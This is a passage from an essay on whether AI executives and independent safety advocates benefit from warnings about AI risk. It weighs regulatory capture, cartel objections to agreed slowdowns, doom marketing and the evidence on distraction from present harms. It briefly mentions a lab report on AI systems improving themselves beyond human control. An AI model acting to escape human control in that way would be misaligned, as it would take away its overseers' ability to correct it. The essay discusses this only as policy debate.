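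The comparison also depends on the kind of law. A ban on Sunday sales helped bootleggers because it closed legal shops without stopping their own trade. They would have had much less reason to support a law that reliably stopped everyone from selling liquor. Licensing could plausibly work like the Sunday ban by leaving the leading labs in business, whereas a ban on training more capable models would stop their main work.

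### Would a pause shut out rivals?

In a September 2026 post on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, "What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like", the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the regulatory capture story doesn't fit what the AI companies were doing. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen agreed that the standard model doesn't apply.

Airline regulation suggests one reason to doubt this charge when the proposal is a pause on frontier training. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out while the established ones flew. A pause would stop the leading AI companies first, because they are the ones training frontier models, while smaller companies could carry on with smaller models. A leading company that asked for a pause would be like an established airline asking the board to ground all large aircraft, which few people would have called regulatory capture.

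Some regulation has already fallen on the leading labs. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, fears about cyberattacks forced the Trump administration to improvise controls twice, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Ball, writing at about this time, pointed out that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a model to a hundred or so government-approved companies. A company that asks for a regulator might get one willing to hold up its best product. Writing about regulatory capture in general, the economist Randall Holcombe has similarly argued that regulated firms can end up at the mercy of the officials who can take away their protection.

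*The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) explains the executives' behaviour differently. It draws on Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, which describes the rivalries between Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each of the three thinks the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, so each sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won. Cowen thinks they do worry about safety, but worry even more about losing. He points out that the companies' race to invest in computing was speeding up despite the talk of a pause.

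This is a plausible account of three very competitive men. If it's right, they might also have a selfish reason to want a slowdown while their own company is ahead. But the account doesn't apply to independent advocates, who have no company in the race.

#### Doctorow's answer

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thinks that a pause would help the leading AI companies precisely because it would stop them too. His argument in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) starts from how easily customers can switch chatbots. He claims that when Anthropic last released a major update, OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude almost overnight. Makers of AI gadgets told him at a trade show that they could change supplier with the click of a mouse. So a company that has just spent a fortune on a model can't simply collect the profits. It and its rivals have to start paying for their next models.

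Suppose two companies equally share a market of $30 billion a year, and each spends $20 billion a year training new models. (These figures are invented too, and leave out all other costs.) Each company takes in $15 billion and loses $5 billion. If one stops training, its customers soon leave. If both stop, each still takes in $15 billion and saves $20 billion. Each company would therefore gladly stop if the other did too, but can't afford to stop alone.

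Doctorow sees two obstacles to such a deal. American antitrust law forbids it, and customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He estimates that these models are only about four months behind the American frontier. He thinks talk of superintelligence could remove both obstacles, because a government that accepts that the risk is existential can excuse the companies from antitrust law and ban the Chinese models. He adds that big technology companies have a history of avoiding competition. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year, which he sees as payment for staying out of search, and several large companies once secretly agreed not to poach each other's engineers.

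Doctorow also argues that the big AI companies may never make a profit, but his argument here doesn't depend on that. It depends only on training being very expensive and competition forcing companies to keep paying for it. His argument exposes a gap in the case against capture by showing how a rule that binds the leading companies could still benefit them.

But a moratorium on training would rescue the leading companies in the way Doctorow describes only if the government also banned existing open models. A ban on training doesn't remove models that people have already downloaded. If all training stopped tomorrow, the Chinese models would still be available, nearly as good as the best American ones and much cheaper to use. The leading companies would save their training budgets but lose the quality advantage that justifies their prices.

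A limit on capability that still let slower companies catch up would be worse for the leaders. If rivals were four months behind, a limit that stopped the leaders from advancing for six months would let those rivals draw level. The leading companies have also spent heavily on data centres, which they expected to use to serve customers of better models.

Doctorow's story also predicts the rise in computing spending that Cowen points to, because a company that wants to stop spending can't do so until the others stop. Long contracts would be better evidence against Doctorow, since a company that expected a government to rescue it soon wouldn't commit to paying for more computing several years from now.

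Another common objection also fails to distinguish executives who are frightened of AI from those who just want to save money. In July 2026, 1,134 people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the reply of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes the same complaint in its title. It's a fair objection to put to a chief executive who signed, but either kind of executive would refuse to stop alone, because rivals would carry on.

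### Is an agreed slowdown a cartel?

Pacing raises a more direct problem than a ban does. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce, usually so they can charge more. American antitrust law has prohibited such agreements since the Sherman Act of 1890. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met to decide how quickly each would improve its models, they would be agreeing to limit what they compete on most.

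Amodei acknowledged the antitrust concern in September, when he wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, the companies' discussions. Erickson treats that statement as close to a confession. Sacks replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

People who want much stricter regulation than Sacks does have made the same objection. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says AI companies announce that their products could cause mass destruction and then ask for immunity from laws against collusion, a special regulator of their own, and a federal law that overrides state laws. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also propose a way to structure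 safety talks between the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

The objection is strong because it doesn't depend on motives. In Ball's account of how labs make money, a new model is most profitable in the months before rivals catch up. If the government delays one company's model, that company loses some of those months. If all the leading companies agree to slow down together, rivals take longer to catch up and the profitable months last longer. Customers would then pay more for older models, even if everyone who agreed to the slowdown was thinking only about human extinction.

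Some people with no lab to protect also want an antitrust exemption. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI and its risks, describes a waiver as the easiest concrete first step. He wants the labs to be able to talk to each other and test each other's models. In Yandle's terms, he is a Baptist who supports the law knowing that the bootleggers would like it too. But his preferred way to regulate AI is strict liability for developers, which Erickson accuses Amodei of leaving out.

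An exemption could be much narrower than the critics fear. It could let companies share safety test results without letting them agree on release dates, and neither requires them to discuss prices. If a slowdown is necessary, a government could set the limit itself and enforce it against every company, so the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves. That would address most of the cartel objection, though companies could still lobby over the limit.

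### Capturing the rules and writing them

The conservative columnist Timothy Carney also thinks "capture" is the wrong word, but for a less flattering reason than Tabarrok's. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it is their "father". Capture usually means that an industry gradually wins over an agency the government set up to protect the public, whereas in Carney's account the industry helps design the rules from the start.

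Evidence of capture would come from how an agency behaves after years of dealing with an industry. Evidence that companies wrote the rules would come from drafts, lobbying records and early meetings, and a critic could look for it before any agency exists. Carney's version fits 2026 better, since the United States has no long-established AI regulator to capture. It also has some support, as Axios found in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis basically agreed on a rough framework for regulation, including outside testing of frontier models before release.

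But agreement on a policy doesn't show who thought of it, since a company can endorse a rule that campaigners wrote. It also doesn't show that the policy is bad. Engstrom (2013) points out that calling a rule captured means comparing it with the rule a public-spirited government would have made, and people can describe almost any policy as in the public interest. For AI, that comparison depends on how dangerous AI is. If the most capable models could kill large numbers of people, a careful government might demand expensive tests even though some startups would fail. If they couldn't, the same tests would mostly benefit the leading companies. So the capture argument can't settle whether the warnings are true, because it depends on the answer.

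Historians have found capture theorists careless before. In the early days of American radio, the government decided against opening more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and some scholars later blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes research that found that engineers worried about interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose more of the airwaves. The broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

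Companies can also use the accusation themselves. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* is an online essay about industries that allege "regulatory capture" to stop regulation. The tactic works best on people who already distrust big companies. A company can profit from having no rules as well as from rules that suit it, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that capture by AI companies could hinder safety and fairness as well as innovation. Andreessen and Sacks could still be right about licensing, but judging their argument also requires asking who would gain if no law passed.

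### Which policies the arguments cover

Critics often make these arguments about "AI regulation" in general, but each one works well against some policies and badly against others.

| Argument | Licensing and audits | Agreed pacing | Ban that also binds the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Strong if small companies must comply, weak if the law exempts them | Applies only to any audits that come with it | Weak, since no company can pay for permission to continue |
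| The cartel objection | Weak, since companies need no agreement with each other | Strong if the companies set the pace, weaker if the government does | Weak if lawmakers set the terms |
| Doctorow's rescue | Weak, since the spending race continues | Strong if the agreement also restrains open rivals | Partial, since training costs fall but existing open models still compete |
| Carney's point about authorship | Strong if the companies drafted the rules | Strong, since lab executives proposed it | Weak, since Amodei and Altman reject a halt |

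Tabarrok's objection is most convincing for the policies in the last column, which are the ones the pause activists want. The executives mostly want the policies in the other two columns. A critic who says that PauseAI is helping the leading companies therefore needs a further argument. The usual one is that politicians who hear demands for a ban will pass something milder, such as licensing, which the companies will then shape. This could easily happen, as the environmentalists found with scrubbers, but the companies would then gain because the activists failed to get what they asked for.

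## The charge that warnings sell the product and hide present harms

A warning could also help AI companies even if it leads to no new law. It might advertise their products, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. It might also draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, poorly paid data labelling, and the growing power of a few companies.

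Critics often make both arguments together. The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says doomsday stories exist to "misrepresent what modern software is capable of, and spook lawmakers" into passing terrible laws. The first claim is about what buyers believe, and the second is about what lawmakers do. Talk of danger could influence one group without influencing the other, so each argument needs its own evidence.

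### Danger as advertising

The columnist Brian Merchant laid out the advertising argument early and fully in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), while the pause letter was in the news. Altman had just called himself "a little bit scared" of the technology he was selling. Merchant argued that executives keep saying such things in public because it is good marketing. In his account, ordinary people try a service because it sounds scary, and large companies, which he expected to bring OpenAI most of its income, buy it because they fear being left behind. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they thought competitors would.

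Noble's managers, though, feared their competitors, not the machines. This matters because AI executives give more than one kind of warning. If they say that AI threatens most jobs, an employer learns that the product might replace staff. If they say that people could lose control of AI, the employer learns that the product might not follow instructions, which is an odd selling point. Merchant's argument fits the first warning much better than the second. He thought that "scaring off customers isn't a concern" for a company that sells fearsome power, but he had no evidence that customers notice the power and ignore the danger.

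He was accusing OpenAI and other companies that sell AI, but his column opens with the pause letter, which hundreds of researchers had signed. He then writes that "AI doomsaying is absolutely everywhere right now", which he says is just what OpenAI wants. He thus makes the researchers' alarm part of OpenAI's marketing, although he never accuses them of anything. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) goes further and describes public fears as "drummed up by the company's own former and current staff" and by Anthropic's leaders. Coxon, the best-known of the former staff, had resigned to accuse those leaders.

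Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), he mocked Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, which had come out that month and discussed AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report about how its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can't do anything about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Critics had long called such warnings "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

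Newport argues that the companies' conduct is indefensible whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, he says, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the other labs too. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

This is a good argument against a chief executive, but not for the claim that warning of danger helps sell a product. Ford would never publish that report, because people would stop buying the trucks. One of Newport's readers made a similar point under the essay, noting that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business carried grave risks and worked hard to hide them.

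Newport criticises only the companies, and his dilemma favours the independent advocates. PauseAI's volunteers believe AI might kill everyone and are trying to stop every lab, as he says anyone with that belief should.

He later put more weight on the executives' sincerity. In an essay for *The New York Times* that September, he traced the executives' outlook to some esoteric Silicon Valley movements and concluded that the executives "are weirder than we realize". Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, presents this as a rival to Merchant's theory of doom marketing. The two do conflict, since executives who believe their own warnings aren't inventing them to sell software. Barrett himself calls the warnings a "misdirection play" by chief executives who don't want to regulate themselves or have the government do it, but he doesn't extend this charge to campaigners.

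Newport also thinks the warnings are false. After Coxon's resignation, Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. If that is right, the warnings are wrong regardless of who gives them or what they gain from it, and critics can reject them without claiming that they are marketing.

### What the companies tell buyers and investors

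If danger sold AI, companies would presumably put it in their advertisements. They mostly advertise convenience. Mother Jones (2026) recalls a Google commercial in which its Gemini model helped to write a child's letter. Google took it off the air because viewers wondered why a parent would hand that job to a machine. (An executive's frightening interview might still work as free publicity alongside the commercials.)

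Talk of danger may impress investors more easily than customers, because a customer has to deal with a product that misbehaves, while a shareholder can lose only the price of the shares and might make a fortune. So Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, is a better place to look for danger used as a sales pitch.

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

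American law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out. This explains much of the length of Anthropic's risk section, but not all of it. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic took 93 pages to describe its risks, while SpaceX, which also builds AI, took only 38.

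Most of those pages describe danger as a threat to the business. Anthropic wrote that if its models developed faster than its safety measures, it could face accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The founders' letter sounds more like what Merchant had in mind. They wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic largely to avoid the dangers. An investor could easily read this as a pitch for a very powerful product from an unusually careful company.

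Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and had the opposite complaint. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. The filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of making AI do what people intend as fairly ordinary engineering. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he would probably find most corporate documents too calm. But Amodei had written far more alarming things in his essays six weeks earlier. If Amodei thought fear attracted investors, it's strange that the company toned down its warnings for them.

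The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus didn't put investors off. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This doesn't show that the warnings helped. Every buyer had access to the same prospectus, so there is no comparison group that saw the company without the warnings. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about twelvefold in a year, which could explain the demand.

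Nobody seems to have published a study of how investors or business customers respond to warnings that AI could be catastrophic. It wouldn't be very hard to do. Researchers could show purchasing managers two descriptions of the same product, one with a warning about losing control of it, and ask what they would pay. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, someone could also check whether they rise or fall after Amodei gives a frightening speech. Until someone does this research, both the argument that warnings work as advertising and the reply that danger would scare buyers off are guesses about how investors and customers react.

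### Danger as a distraction

The argument that warnings about AI's existential risks distract from its present harms is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the worry to a 2016 article in *Nature*. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 also feared that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues.

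The charge became a public quarrel in March 2023, and the first target was a group of campaigners. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, answered the pause letter within days in a joint statement with Bender and two other researchers. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future systems and left out the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power. Gebru also thought it harmful to credit language models with "human-competitive intelligence", the letter's phrase. She complained that campaigners who meant to restrain the companies were repeating the companies' hype.

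Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that people should focus on real harms, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, rather than "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi cite their essay for the view that the story of existential risk also suits technology companies. That criticism applies to everyone who tells the story, Hinton as well as Altman, whatever Hinton's motives are.

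*Nature*'s editors made a similar argument that June. In a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, they called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and complained of "fearmongering narratives". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* contains a similar complaint, that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring what people elsewhere already suffer.

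#### The tobacco comparison

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, published the most detailed recent version of this charge in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. The cigarette executives decided to ask for more research rather than fight the evidence directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic of flooding the debate with dangers that haven't happened yet, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control their creations.

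His evidence is a change in what officials said. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

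This shows that extinction was added to the official list of risks very quickly, but not that any other risk was dropped. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, kept its rules on hiring, credit and policing and added duties for developers of the most capable models. When the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, its argument was unrelated to extinction: European businesses needed simpler rules to compete.

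Kayser-Bril says he is accusing "executives of AI companies", but both documents he relies on came from campaigners. He writes that in March 2023 "some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium", and adds that none of them abided by it. The heads of the three leading labs did not sign the letter calling for it. He then describes the extinction statement as "published in May 2023 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic", who only signed it. Because he leaves the campaigners out, their work looks like a company strategy.

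#### From executives to "doomers"

Matt Stoller, who writes a newsletter about monopoly power, points to a different present harm. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he argues that the immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the government regulates them. He grants that AI is getting more capable and that "some dangerous events have happened recently".

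His target changes within a few sentences. He first accuses "the executives at the top AI companies" of having "engineered a slow-motion panic". He then describes the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger, neither of whom ran a company, and writes that "the people making them are nicknamed 'AI Doomers'" or the "AI Safety" movement. He says this group loosely includes the network that used to surround Sam Bankman-Fried. In the next paragraph, he writes that Anthropic's share sale is about to create "AI doomer billionaires and millionaires".

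That last phrase is true of Anthropic's founders and many of their staff. But a volunteer at PauseAI is also an "AI doomer" as Stoller uses the term, and won't make any money from the sale. Stoller's worry about companies writing their own rules doesn't depend on the wider label, and would be just as serious if effective altruism had never existed.

Other writers treat the groups as one from the beginning. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in the weeks after the pause letter, lists OpenAI and Yudkowsky together as influential doomers. On the personal website fromjason.xyz, the author applies the phrase "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" to an interview with Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. Soares doesn't work for a frontier lab. He could still distract people, but calling him a decoy implies that someone is deliberately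 using him to do so, and the author would need to identify who that is.

### Do people forget about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British.

They divided the participants into four main groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

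Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower than the control group.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's present harms. As intended, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12 points, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many tests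 they ran.

One result did suggest some distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this fell just short of statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The third and largest experiment tested the same effect and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The first result was therefore probably due to chance too, though a small effect in some groups of people remains possible.

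Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This held even for people who had just read five headlines about the end of the world. Barrett's neighbours in New Jersey similarly seem to have kept worrying about immediate harms while worrying about existential ones. At a meeting with their congresswoman in September 2026, they asked about data centres using up resources and about self-improving machines taking over.

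The experiments are good evidence that frightening people about extinction doesn't make them stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But reading five headlines once isn't much like three years of news coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023, so if that year's talk of extinction had already distracted everybody, the experiments couldn't have detected it.

A rating scale also lets people report more worry about every risk at once. Distraction means focusing on one risk at the expense of another, so a ranking would be a better test, because one risk can move up only if another moves down. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, but their published analysis of distraction uses the ratings. The second experiment also included a question about how powerful participants thought AI was, which is the belief Merchant's argument depends on, but the article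 doesn't report their responses.

### Lawmakers and newsrooms

The critics mostly worry about people who have to choose which AI harms to focus on. A newspaper, for example, has a limited number of reporters, so a story about extinction may replace one about automated welfare decisions. The experiments added headlines without removing any, so they can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to count stories about present harms before and after a burst of extinction coverage, and account for other events in the news.

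Legislators have limited time too, and they hear from lobbyists and party leaders as well as from headlines. A survey of the public can't show which hearings a committee cancelled or which clause it dropped from a bill. The only evidence is scattered examples, which support different conclusions. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and wrote that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee's members had heard the warnings and still paid attention to present harms, though they evidently thought other people might not.

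Action on a present harm could also distract the US Congress from other AI risks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that if a bill on chatbots passed, politicians could say they had dealt with AI and leave existential risk, cybersecurity and lost jobs stuck in partisan gridlock.

Some politicians take up both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. Sanders promised in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, and earlier that year he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the building of data centres, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports.

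Warnings about extinction may not be a good way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reviewed campaigns about AI and tested messages of their own. They found that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. That was ten months before Coxon resigned, so public attitudes may have changed since. But if their finding still holds, talking about extinction would be a poor way for a company to distract people from the harm its products do today.

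## The case that executives and advocates are two groups with opposed aims

Someone can defend independent advocates against these charges without first proving that AI is dangerous. They only have to show that the advocates have their own reasons for warning about it and want something the companies don't. The usual case for this has three premises:

1. People worried that AI could be catastrophic before any frontier lab existed.
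2. Many of the people who worry about it now have no stake in a frontier lab.
3. Many of those people want the labs to stop their main activity, which is training more capable models.

If the worry about AI is older than the labs, the labs can't have invented it to sell their products. If people with nothing to sell share it, profit doesn't explain why they believe it. And if those people want training stopped, their success would hurt the labs.

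How long people have worried about AI does little to separate the two groups, though. Yudkowsky worried early, but so did Amodei, who now has an enormous stake in Anthropic and wants training to continue. Hinton and Bengio began campaigning only in 2023. The case depends much more on who has a stake in the labs and who wants them to stop training.

### Defending advocates and defending executives

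Alexander gives three reasons to reject the idea that AI companies are behind the warnings. Experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as experts who work for them. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Only the point about unaffiliated experts concerns the advocates. Alexander uses the others mostly to defend the executives. He describes a long feud at OpenAI between a faction led by Amodei that put safety first and one led by Brockman that put business first, which Brockman usually won. Amodei kept insisting that their work was too dangerous to release, and was anxious "to the point of paranoia". If this is accurate, Amodei was annoying his colleagues with such warnings years before he had a company of his own to promote, which is decent evidence that he means them.

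If it came out that Amodei and Altman had never believed their own warnings, that would not be evidence about PauseAI, and Hinton would still have the same reasons to worry. Hinton's honesty isn't evidence of Altman's either. By defending executives and advocates in one essay, Alexander risks encouraging readers to judge them together, which is the habit he is arguing against. A reader who distrusts Altman may reject the whole essay.

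The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks it's a good instinct to ignore executives with a conflict of interest and listen to experts, such as Bengio, who understand the technology but have no vested interest in playing its risks up or down. He still pays some attention to the executives, and suspects that what they said a decade ago was close to what they really thought. His advice is easy to follow with Bengio but harder to follow on frontier models themselves, because many of the people who know them best learned about them inside a lab.

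David Krueger, an AI researcher, defended both executives and advocates before a Canadian parliamentary committee, but treated them as separate groups. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, he called the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", and said he had been in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He commended the chief executives for acknowledging the risks, but said they might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. Mostly he thought they were desperate. He said they believe they are a few years away from building something that scares them and would like someone to defuse the race, but generally don't think anyone can.

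Krueger thinks they are wrong about that. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of computer chips and a lot of energy, so he wants to stop anyone in the world from getting enough of either to continue at the current pace. He also said that some people in the industry want to make "tons of money" and that some would like AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

Krueger's testimony is better evidence of opposed aims than Alexander's essay, because Krueger believes the executives' fear is sincere and still wants to take away the chips their companies depend on.

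### Executives who are sincere and want to win

Someone can accept that an executive is sincere and still not trust him. Cowen's account of the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk allows for both sincerity and distrust. He considers it too cynical to say that they only want money, since each already has plenty. He thinks they want power, meaning the ability to achieve their ends before anyone else does, and that selfishness and altruism both lead each of them to seek it. Cowen concludes that the main lesson for anyone who cites these men as authorities on AI should be that who gets it matters most.

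Pause activists disagree with the executives Cowen describes about whether it matters which company builds superintelligence first. The executives think it matters enormously. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone whichever company built it, including Anthropic. An executive and an activist can therefore say the same thing about extinction, but the executive takes it as a reason to build superintelligence first and the activist takes it as a reason not to build it.

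*Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) describes one popular story in which the world has to slow AI down to keep control of it, and another in which the United States has to beat China to it. The essay calls it "weird" that many of the big players want to believe both. They may do so because they think AI is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. Someone with that view can comfortably believe both stories, and would most like everyone else to slow down.

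Karpf is harsher than Cowen. Of the three men, he credits only Amodei with sincerity, and he remarks that even Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". A week earlier, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) was closer to Cowen's view, writing that each of the three had convinced himself that humanity's fate depended on his own company getting there first.

Karpf uses banking to explain why even a sincere executive needs a regulator. Amodei had compared his proposed evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks tolerate them for fear of large fines. An evaluator invited by the company reminds him more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

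It's a good argument, and it works just as well if Amodei is honest, because an honest executive has the same investors and rivals as a dishonest one. It also doesn't count against pause activists, who want governments to enforce a halt because they don't expect the companies to stop voluntarily.

### Did the people who warn about AI start the race?

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (June 2024), the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the "doomers" who say it could kill everyone. AGI means AI that rivals people in every area.

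DeepMind is the best example. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010. Afterwards, at Thiel's mansion, Hassabis asked him for money to start DeepMind, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had long been active in Yudkowsky's online circles. He had posted on a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI starts redesigning itself.

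Torres also describes the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and then in Anthropic, but also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its pause letter. Altman has joked that Yudkowsky may deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for getting so many people interested in AGI.

Torres thinks many of these people reasoned that someone would build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them. Now they want governments to turn to them for solutions, which Torres compares to drilling a hole in a boat and then asking to be made captain.

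Some people inside the AI safety movement say similar things. Akash shared an essay on effective altruism's online forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, and one commenter wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". Another comment suggested that effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". *What just happened?*, an insider's essay, describes a community that hardly criticised AGI companies until recently. If that description is right, many advocates have opposed the companies for a much shorter time than they have worried about AI.

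Torres's history seriously undermines the argument that the worry about AI must be harmless because it is older than the companies. The worry also helped to start those companies, since people who hear that a technology could be more powerful than anything before it sometimes decide to build it.

Torres goes further and finds it plausible that there would be no AGI race without the doomers, which is much harder to show. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun developed deep learning for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky, and once it worked, large companies had obvious commercial reasons to invest in it.

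Torres also uses "doomer" for people in very different positions. Altman, Amodei, Legg and Musk founded AI companies, and Tallinn invested in two. Torres asks why people who fear the race don't quit it, which is a fair question for all five. Yudkowsky can answer that he isn't in it. He wants an international treaty to halt the research, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that break it. Torres finds this proposal alarming, as many people would, but it would shut down the companies Yudkowsky helped to inspire.

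People can also help to start something and later oppose it. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the 1939 letter that urged the American government to look into atomic bombs. In July 1945 he collected signatures against using one on Japan without warning. Helping to start the project made him partly responsible for the bomb, but it didn't give him a stake in its use.

### Advocates who disagree about stopping

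Some people who don't run an AI company still think careful people should build the technology before careless people do. Alexander is one of them, at least as a last resort. In a second post that autumn, *Against SURA*, he criticised a strategy he named "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think a safety-minded lab should stop even if its rivals carry on, and that its safety-minded employees should quit, according to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

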